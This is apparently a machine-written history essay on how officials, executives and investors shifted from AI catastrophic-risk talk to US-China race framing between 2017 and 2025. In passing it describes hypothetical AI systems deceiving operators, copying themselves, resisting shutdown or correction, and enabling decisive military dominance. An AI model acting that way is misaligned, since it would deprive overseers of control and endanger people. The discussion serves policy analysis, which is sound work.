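# How Elite Opinion on AI Moved from Safety to Competition, 2024–2025

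## Catastrophic risk and national competition as two ways of framing AI

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a later summit in the same series that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Many governments and company leaders had at first described advanced AI as a possible catastrophe that called for joint caution. By 2025 many of them described it as a contest between nations, above all between the United States and China.

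Elite opinion means what officials, legislators, company leaders, investors, advisers and prominent writers on policy believe or say. Some researchers define the group more narrowly. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a study of how technology leaders write about AI, covers 19 people: the heads and technology chiefs of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest share of the generative AI market, the managing partners of four venture capital firms, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. These people direct money and development, but the list includes no officials, legislators or scientists of the kind who testify to parliaments, so it can cover only part of a shift that also took place in governments.

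### What each framing contains

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame an issue is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, the moral judgement it deserves and the remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in US news. Editors presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and American support for the other side as the remedy.

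A frame can change people's decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. The two framings of AI also differ in emphasis, but the people who use them disagree about what AI and China will do as well, and better evidence could in principle settle some of that disagreement.

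Both framings use a few key terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at those tasks, perhaps "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. The people concerned did not see any of this as remote. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that expected dates have since moved much closer.

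In the catastrophic-risk framing, the danger is the technology itself, whoever owns it. Someone may misuse a powerful model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or its developers may lose control of it. These dangers arise because companies build capabilities they do not fully understand, so the companies bear the primary responsibility. The remedies range from testing and shared research to a halt in development. Other countries, including rivals, are fellow potential victims and necessary partners, since an unsafe model in one country can harm all the others.

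Experts and officials in China also voiced this kind of concern. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements by officials and experts in both countries. In one Chinese paper it cites, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards body also told companies to be cautious with any model that could deceive people or copy itself. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that influential people in both countries publicly expressed such views, but not how common those views were.

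In the national-competition framing, the danger is that a rival may get ahead or that a government's own rules may hold its companies back. The remedies are power plants, chip factories, lighter regulation and export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad). Its supporters see other countries as rivals to outpace or allies to win over. For example, in his Paris speech, Vance offered partnership to the governments in the room and warned against deals with authoritarian ones.

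This framing also narrows what people can respectably propose. Entman describes how American elites debated before the 1991 Gulf War whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, but left negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait out of the debate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, a choice that had several legitimate answers becomes a yes-or-no question of national survival, and they have a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A negotiated limit with China would presumably be left out of the debate too.

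Competition over AI is usually called a race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for the competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses. Politicians are less careful with the term. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Often it is unclear what the winner would gain. Sometimes the prize is fairly ordinary, such as export markets, factories and technical standards. Vance likened AI to the steam engine and said it would never replace human beings, which suggests that he did not have an approaching superintelligence in mind.

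The more drastic answer is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress. Better systems build better systems, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its systems for military research and develops, for example, defences that stop nuclear missiles or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back. It can then neutralise any opponent at little cost and hold that position indefinitely.

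Every step in the argument that AI could bring permanent dominance is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead. A person can therefore want their country to win the market for AI and still think permanent dominance is unrealistic.

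Amadori and colleagues call the belief in such an advantage the "dominance doctrine" and compare it with an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably not survive. Believers in either doctrine expect superintelligence soon, expect AI to speed up AI research, and agree that nobody could restrain a superintelligence that had escaped its operators' control. They disagree about whether engineers will solve the problem of control in time. News of faster progress therefore does not favour one framing over the other, and can make the same listener both more frightened of the technology and more anxious to have it first.

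Some of the best-known people in the field both warn of catastrophic risk and want their country to stay ahead in AI. According to Wasil and Durgin, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. In 2025 Amodei wrote that companies in the United States and other democracies needed better models than China's to prevail. These positions are compatible for someone who believes that superintelligence will be built and that their own country will be more careful than its rival. On that view, a lead is itself a safety measure, because the leader has room to slow down when development becomes dangerous.

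Rendall and colleagues think the argument for striving to be first defeats itself. They write that it risks a race to the bottom on safety practices, and that American racing could provoke a Chinese effort that does not yet appear to exist. American restraint would achieve less if China is going to race regardless, but otherwise the United States is partly responsible for the race. A person who believes both that AI poses a catastrophic risk and that the country must compete still has to rank these beliefs when a safety test would delay a model by three months and a competitor is two months behind. Most of the change in opinion that matters between 2023 and 2025 is in that ranking, which a speaker can change without giving up either belief. Even Vance acknowledged in Paris that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

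### Belief, language and policy

What a person privately believes, what they say in public and what their government or company does can each move without the others.

Belief is the hardest to observe, because researchers have almost nothing to go on but public statements, which speakers fit to their audience. Pérez-Urbina scored 14 texts by seven technology leaders, published between 2017 and 2025, for how far each expressed excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Five of the seven leaders scored higher in their later text. Sundar Pichai of Google went from a balanced essay in 2020, *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, to a one-sided celebration of innovation in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI moved from a moderate score to an extreme one within 2024. He may have changed his mind that quickly, but writing for a different purpose and readership would produce the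 same scores, and Pérez-Urbina warns against reading them as changes of conviction. The scores also measure faith in technology, which is related to talk of an AI race but distinct from it.

AI leaders who did not back a pause in development did not necessarily dismiss the risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Of Pérez-Urbina's 19 leaders, 18 did not sign, which Pérez-Urbina takes as an indication that they already diverged from the dominant talk of safety. Yet two months later three of those 18, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Amadori and colleagues recount.

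Public language is easier to track, but counting words can mislead. In US politics, "AI safety" came to cover bias and misinformation as well as work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. An official who drops the phrase may be rejecting content moderation and have no settled view on loss of control. Entman made the general objection three decades ago that counting favourable and unfavourable terms misses which ones stand out to the audience and how they relate to each other.

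At first, policy changed less than the language used to describe it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found considerable continuity across the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations. Controls on chip exports began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. All three administrations tried to shape global technical standards and kept some channel open to Beijing. They judged the "most notable shift" to be in framing. They wrote early in Trump's second term, so the finding is weak evidence about what came later. It does show that the Biden administration was already restricting China's access to the hardware for advanced AI when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so competition was policy well before it became the main public theme.

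Policy can also be less competitive than the rhetoric. Although his administration talked of winning a race, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are used to build and run AI models, to approved customers in China. A government that believed the winner would gain permanent dominance would have little reason to let its rival buy chips that could help it win.

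### Four explanations for the shift

Attention to the risks may simply have faded. Officials have limited time, and they pay less attention to a warning when no visible disaster follows. If this explanation is right, talk of AI risk should have declined everywhere, including in both American parties, companies and foreign governments, and the decline should have been gradual, with no obvious trigger. But fading attention does not explain why people who stopped talking about catastrophe started talking about China.

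Counter-mobilization could explain the shift. The term means an organised effort, through money, lobbying and argument, to defeat a rival movement's agenda, in this case that of people who wanted AI regulated for safety. If this drove the shift, opinion should have changed after the campaign spending, first among the politicians whom the campaigners courted, and in the campaigners' own phrases. Pérez-Urbina partly favours this explanation and argues that the dominance of safety talk in early 2023 provoked technology leaders into dismissing it. The supporting figure is weak evidence. Four of the five texts most dismissive of concerns appeared after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but so did ten of the 14 texts in the sample, so chance alone would give between three and four.

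Events may instead have caused the shift of 2024–2025. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that changes what policymakers pay attention to. If such events moved opinion, the change should be abrupt and datable, and it should appear at about the same time across parties and countries, including among people whose jobs and donors had not changed. A rival's breakthrough should push opinion towards competition and a serious accident should push it back towards caution, so on this explanation the shift is reversible.

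The shift may instead have come mostly from new people taking office, with few individuals changing their views. If so, changes in rhetoric should coincide with elections and appointments, former officials should still talk about AI as they did in government, and countries that kept their governments should show little change. Company executives are a useful check because voters do not replace them.

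Dates alone cannot show whether the shift came from a foreign breakthrough, a change of personnel or lobbying. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, the same month the second Trump administration took office, so either event could explain a jump in race language that winter. Statements by people who held the same post before and after that month are better evidence, as are those of governments that faced the same news without an election. The causes may also have reinforced one another, since campaign money can help put new people in office and a foreign breakthrough gives lobbyists a new argument.

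## From China's 2017 plan to the Bletchley summit of 2023

The view of AI development as a race was well established in Washington before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Much of it goes back to July 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an AI development plan. In the plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

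The council presented this partly as catching up. It wrote that the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy, and that China still lacked high-end chips, original results in basic theory and enough top researchers. Much of the plan concerns industry, medicine and an ageing population, though the council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence. The dangers it listed were disrupted employment, violations of privacy and strains on international relations, none of them catastrophic, and it asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable".

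Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, traces American fears of losing to China to China's 2017 plan. Company leaders soon began to use those fears. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

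In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained data on up to 87 million of the site's users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help. According to the US Congress record of the hearing, Zuckerberg accepted that companies should need special consent for features such as face recognition, but said American companies must still be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer treats the testimony as an early case of a company using the race with China to head off regulation, though Zuckerberg was endorsing a rule at the time. His argument already had the form that lobbyists would use years later, in which any restriction at home helps China.

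The fullest official version of the national-competition framing came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Almost all of the framing was therefore in place two years before Bletchley. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led the commission with Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy that also covers the United States, quotes the commission's warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission recommended caution about new regulation and discussed export controls to keep military technology from China. Transformer reports that it also wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

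Scholars disagree about what drove this narrative. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a literature review, found that it rests largely on the military uses of AI, which lead officials to treat the technology as a security matter. Critics in the same literature argue that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology companies and defence contractors. The commission fits both accounts because its members included people who understood the military stakes and people whose industry stood to gain.

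### The chip controls of October 2022

The Biden administration turned this language into law. In a speech three weeks before the new rules, national security adviser Jake Sullivan dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*). For advanced chips, he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces, and he said Russian forces were now using chips from dishwashers. He did not suggest in the speech that AI might be dangerous in itself.

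On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. Exporters now needed a licence, and officials would refuse one by default for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that made the more advanced kinds of chip. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. In it, one official cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, the goal of the 2017 plan.

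*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis the think tank CSIS published soon afterwards, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Both parties in Congress welcomed the policy, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

Some of the thinking behind the controls came from people who worried about catastrophic risk. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make, so a government that controls the chips can influence who builds such models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the policy, traces the idea to researchers who wanted to prevent misuse by anyone, and argues that their concern narrowed to China during 2021 and 2022. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny, one of the officials whose work led to the controls, had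 earlier studied existential risk at Oxford and then worked at Schmidt's commission. It also reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded a think tank where several of the officials had overlapped. Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its main funder, so it has no obvious motive to invent the connection.

This evidence is circumstantial. The official reasons for the controls include neither AGI nor loss of control, and Transformer itself says that Biden's officials were most concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. But the evidence is still enough to rule out the simple account that one group worried about safety and a different group, which favoured competition, later replaced it.

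### The warnings of 2023

Before 2023, politicians who mentioned the risk of an AI catastrophe rarely did much about it. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligence in 2018 and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". Boris Johnson spoke of "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in 2019, but his speech led to no immediate policy (Ritchie et al.).

ChatGPT changed the audience for such warnings. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training runs larger than the one behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. It also called for new regulators, certification of AI systems and legal liability for the harm they cause. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

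On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on extinction. It was much less demanding than the call for a pause, with no account of how AI might cause extinction and no proposed remedy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had just left Google to speak freely about its risks, signed alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The executives could sign without slowing their own work, which probably helps explain why they joined this statement and not the earlier call. But they did lobby for government involvement. According to Ritchie and colleagues, all three met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

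Altman had also testified before a Senate subcommittee that May, at the first of six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, which ran into 2024 and produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach reports that Altman's worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". At the same hearing, Altman asked senators not to let a new law stop innovation by smaller companies and researchers.

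Leach sorted the testimony by theme and found three narratives that industry witnesses repeated and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies are building technology that advances the country's values and interests, and they need light regulation to do it.

The last of these, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", included talk of a race with China. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets. An Nvidia executive urged senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

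Every senator Leach quotes is a Democrat, so competition was not only a Republican theme at the height of concern about risk. But Leach looked specifically for narratives based on faith in progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, and gives examples instead of counts, so the study cannot show whether senators talked more about China than about danger. Leach also writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, which is a stronger claim than the accompanying list supports. Of the 21 witnesses, eight came purely from industry and five more had a present or past tie to it. The rest included academics, media executives and a state election official, and two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes.

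### What governments committed to

In the autumn of 2023 governments wrote catastrophic risk into official documents. The G7 agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima process, which Japan led. In the code, the G7 asked companies to check whether their models could copy themselves or help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants at the Bletchley summit expected the code to become a baseline for leading developers, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

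President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its provisions on the most powerful models concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and the possibility that a model would evade human control through deception. The order required companies developing systems more advanced than any then in existence to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. It also dealt with discrimination, privacy, jobs and American leadership in AI. A later president could cancel the order without Congress, and Trump did so in January 2025.

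The Bletchley Declaration had the widest support and the loosest terms. It did not require any signatory to pass a law or restrict a model. In the UK Government text, the signatories attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to systems that don't act as people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, to support shared research and to develop policies that could differ with national circumstances. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

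The summit also produced some practical measures. A smaller group of countries and the leading companies agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before release. All the countries present welcomed a scientific report on the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the technology, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models. Some participants wanted to go further and presume models dangerous until developers proved them safe, or to turn voluntary promises into law. The participants left these ideas for later summits. They also disagreed about whether the most extreme risks should take priority over problems such as bias and election interference.

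Competition even affected the guest list. Hawks in Britain's Conservative Party opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without it. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The government had created a £100 million taskforce earlier in 2023 to secure "sovereign capabilities" in AI, but ministers turned it towards safety within months, and the Safety Institute grew out of it.

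At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI promised to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their most advanced models tolerable. The Chinese government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, in which the other governments put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

### How deep the 2023 consensus went

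On 17 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, the Biden administration tightened its controls on chip exports to China (Henshall, 2023, *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*). An American company broke the law if it sold a restricted chip to China without a licence, whereas a company that trained the most powerful model in the world only had to report it under the executive order. Governments agreed that catastrophic risk existed but had hardly begun to decide what they would give up to reduce it.

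Officials may have been sincere even though their commitments were weak. Export control was an old practice that already had laws and staff, whereas nobody yet knew how to measure whether a model was safe. Sunak asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Testing institutes and a scientific report were reasonable first steps for people who took the risk seriously, but they would also have suited people who wanted to look serious while committing to little.

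Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column published two days before Biden left office, reports that every background conversation with his senior officials "came back to China". The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the column paraphrases them as saying that "nothing else matters" besides keeping China from getting ahead in AI, and they judged every move and every risk by that test.

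The word "basically" indicates a paraphrase. The officials are anonymous, and the column does not date the conversations, so they may reflect the mood of late 2024 more than that of Bletchley. In an interview in the same column, Sullivan says on the record that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe. He wanted the United States to win the "AI arms race" and wanted Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. Someone who cared only about beating China would have had little reason to recommend such cooperation.

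Sullivan's 2022 speech and the chip controls support a weaker version of the claim, that Biden's officials made the lead over China their first aim and added safety to it. If so, the talk of a race in 2025 was partly a return to Washington's view in 2021, and a comparison that starts at Bletchley will exaggerate how far American opinion moved.

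## The accelerationist and abundance arguments, 2023–2025

In June 2023, a week after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay attacking the fears behind it. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). Biden's officials wanted both safety and a lead over China, but Andreessen argued that most of the danger was imaginary and that the lead mattered most.

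In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (a16z, 2023), Andreessen dismissed fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, destroy jobs or concentrate wealth. He accepted a fifth concern, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but thought existing laws and AI-based defences could cope. He then argued that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." He wanted the West to race for superiority in AI, as Ronald Reagan had done against the Soviet Union, and to push AI into the economy as fast as possible.

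Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Andreessen (2023) followed this with a wider creed, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He endorsed accelerationism, which in AI means that companies should develop the technology as fast as possible with few restrictions. He also listed "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for a single long campaign against technology. His June essay had already tied AI safety to social media moderation and warned of "thought police". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems do what people intend, but Andreessen used it to mean controlling speech. This gave readers who disliked content moderation a reason to distrust anyone who talked about AI safety, whatever that person meant by it.

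The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", headed by two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Both were leading voices of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which Jezos announced in a tweet in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a Twitter discussion in March 2023, transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), Jezos said the group had wanted to "troll" effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk.

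The theory behind the joke, which Beff sets out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, is stranger than Andreessen's and starts from physics. Beff argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that finds energy and puts it to use. Regulators cannot steer such a system because they see only part of it and rely on crude models, and by suppressing variety they remove what lets it adapt. He concludes that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe". One reader objected in a comment, describing a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body would nourish younger organisms. The objection seems right, since a tendency in nature gives nobody a reason to want its result.

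Beff also claims no particular allegiance to biological life and expects higher forms of intelligence to win out, whereas Andreessen insists that AI is a tool that people own and control. Beff is closer here to the safety advocates, many of whom also think AI could displace humanity, though Beff welcomes the prospect. Politicians could use Andreessen's version, which emphasized cures, jobs and competition with China, but they probably would not have repeated Beff's.

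### Four arguments and the replies to them

Andreessen's gravest charge in the manifesto is that any slowing of AI will cost lives, because AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes. He called such deaths "a form of murder". He saw nuclear power as a precedent, a safe source of energy that the precautionary principle had held back.

Delaying advanced AI also delays its benefits, and people who call for a pause seldom count that loss. Even so, a delay could save more lives than it loses. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lose six million lives. A 0.075 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive would mean the same number of expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage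 points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. A pause that merely let careless developers catch up might not lower the risk. Andreessen puts the risk at practically zero, and on that estimate the calculation would not favour delay.

He argued that the risk is zero because AI has no goals, is not alive and will not come to life any more than a toaster will. He wrote that the people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near.

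*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for the risk. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and acquires resources, so the system may resist correction. If it has also become far more capable than people, they may be unable to regain control. The argument does not depend on AI being alive or having desires, just as a chess program can defend its king without either.

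Researchers can test several of these steps, such as whether a model deceives its operators, resists shutdown or helps with a biological weapon. They cannot safely test the final step, human extinction, or test Andreessen's forecast of a safe outcome in advance. Still, his demand for evidence had some force. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter, observed after the 2024 election that many predictions of dangerous capabilities had not come true and that AI agents were still too brittle for sophisticated misuse. However, this judgement applied to the models of 2024, and the warnings were mostly about later ones.

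Andreessen explained the push for AI regulation with the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers." During Prohibition, Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, he wrote, people who sincerely fear catastrophe provide cover for large companies that want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. He thought the banking reforms after 2008 had followed the same pattern and left the biggest banks bigger.

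In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned this into a political programme for startups, or "Little Tech", and promised to support or oppose politicians of either party on that issue alone. AI was one of several grievances, alongside the treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) reported that their firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees in about seven months, most of it into Fairshake, which campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry rather than on AI.

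Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small companies, so the worry that regulation favors incumbents is reasonable in general, but whether it applies to a particular rule depends on whom the rule covers. Andreessen's suspicion of people who are paid to worry about AI also applies to those who profit from building it, including Andreessen himself, whose firm had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies.

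On China, Andreessen wrote that the government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that system abroad. Even if he is right, American restraint would not necessarily hand China the lead. Transformer points out that China's main plan for applying AI across its economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power for a state project. Andreessen's argument is also hard to reconcile with his claim, made to show that bans are futile, that AI is only "math and code" and "will be everywhere", like air. If AI spreads that easily, an American lead will not last long, however fast American companies go.

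### The OpenAI board crisis and Cowen's verdict

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled the company through a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity, not investors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest backer, and Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

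The directors gave the public almost no explanation. The interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said the dismissal was not about any specific disagreement over safety, and Toner said months later that the board had lost trust in Altman because he withheld information from it. But both women on the board had ties to effective altruism, and many investors and founders saw the affair as an attempt by safety advocates to wreck a successful company. It made the advocates look reckless to people who had been neutral. It also showed that a board designed to put safety above profit could not dismiss a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep.

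The wider damage is harder to establish. In May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a Bloomberg column about the AI safety movement and excerpted it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *The death of the AI safety movement?* He made a milder claim than the title suggests, writing that "AI safetyism" had "peaked" as an intellectual movement, though safety work would continue. He dated the peak to March 2023, when the letter calling for a pause was published, eight months before the crisis at OpenAI.

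Cowen's main evidence was a plan for federal AI policy from a group of senators under Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader. The plan promised extensive support for research and stressed that staying ahead was important to national security. Cowen inferred that lawmakers would rather face the risks of American AI than Chinese AI with no American counterweight, and that China's secrecy early in the Covid pandemic had strengthened that preference. He also noted that the leading companies had all released better models that spring.

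Cowen had opposed the pause from the start, and his evidence supports the narrower claim that Congress was not going to slow AI down, though he called the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states the biggest obstacle to development. Air Street Press offered a different explanation, that the debate had cooled partly because governments had started acting and the safety side had won much of what it asked for. By then, the leading companies were submitting their most powerful systems to Britain's AI Safety Institute or its American counterpart before release.

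### California's SB 1047

One of the state bills Cowen mentioned, California's SB 1047, became the first major test for both sides. The final version of the bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, did not require developers to get anyone's approval, although Cowen had described the proposal as requiring "pre-approval for advanced systems". It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models.

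In the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to do the following:

- protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control
- write and publish a safety protocol, with tests for whether the model could cause "critical harm"
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

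"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure; or harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision. The bill also protected whistleblowers. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Wiener said he was asking companies to do the safety tests they had already promised in public, which is largely true of the promises they made in Seoul that May.

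The bill's sponsors were the youth organisation Encode Justice, the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic gave cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). These positions are some evidence against the theory that big companies wanted regulation to crush small ones.

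Andreessen Horowitz ran the most visible campaign against the bill. According to *Lies and deception*, a hostile account by Lovely, it hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) argued that even young startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, which is not the same as spending it on one model. The three existing models it named as meeting one of the bill's computing thresholds came from Google, Meta and, probably, OpenAI. The firm's better objections to the draft of that date were that it set no minimum cost for modified models and that rivals could obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The legislature fixed both problems before passing the bill, but the firm still wanted it stopped.

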